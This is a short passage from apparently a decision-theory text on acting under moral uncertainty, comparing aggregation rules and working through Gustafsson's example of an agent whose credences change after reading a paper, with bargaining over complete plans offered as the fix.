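| Trimmed mean | Yes | Fully, except for discarded values | Yes |
| Highest median | Yes | Hardly at all | Only across separate decisions |
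| Credences adjusted for each action | Yes | Fully, with changing weights | Yes |

Gustafsson's case of the agent about to read a paper is a good test of stability over time. Always going down is worth 4 according to both theories, while always going up is worth only 3.4 on average. An agent that chooses the option with the highest median after reading always goes up, and so does one whose parliament adopts the option with the most votes. An agent that maximizes the Nash product, with the worst result in each theory as the fallback, goes up with probability 60%, which is worth 3.64. All three rules do worse than always going down.

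Bargaining over complete plans before reading solves this. The parliament and the Nash product then both choose the plan of always going down, because no other plan is as good a compromise. But the agent has to keep to the bargain after its credences change, even if renegotiating would now favor the theory that has gained credence. The bargain must also include every relevant theory or model from the start. If the agent later discovers a world model nobody had thought of, no earlier agreement gives that model a share.
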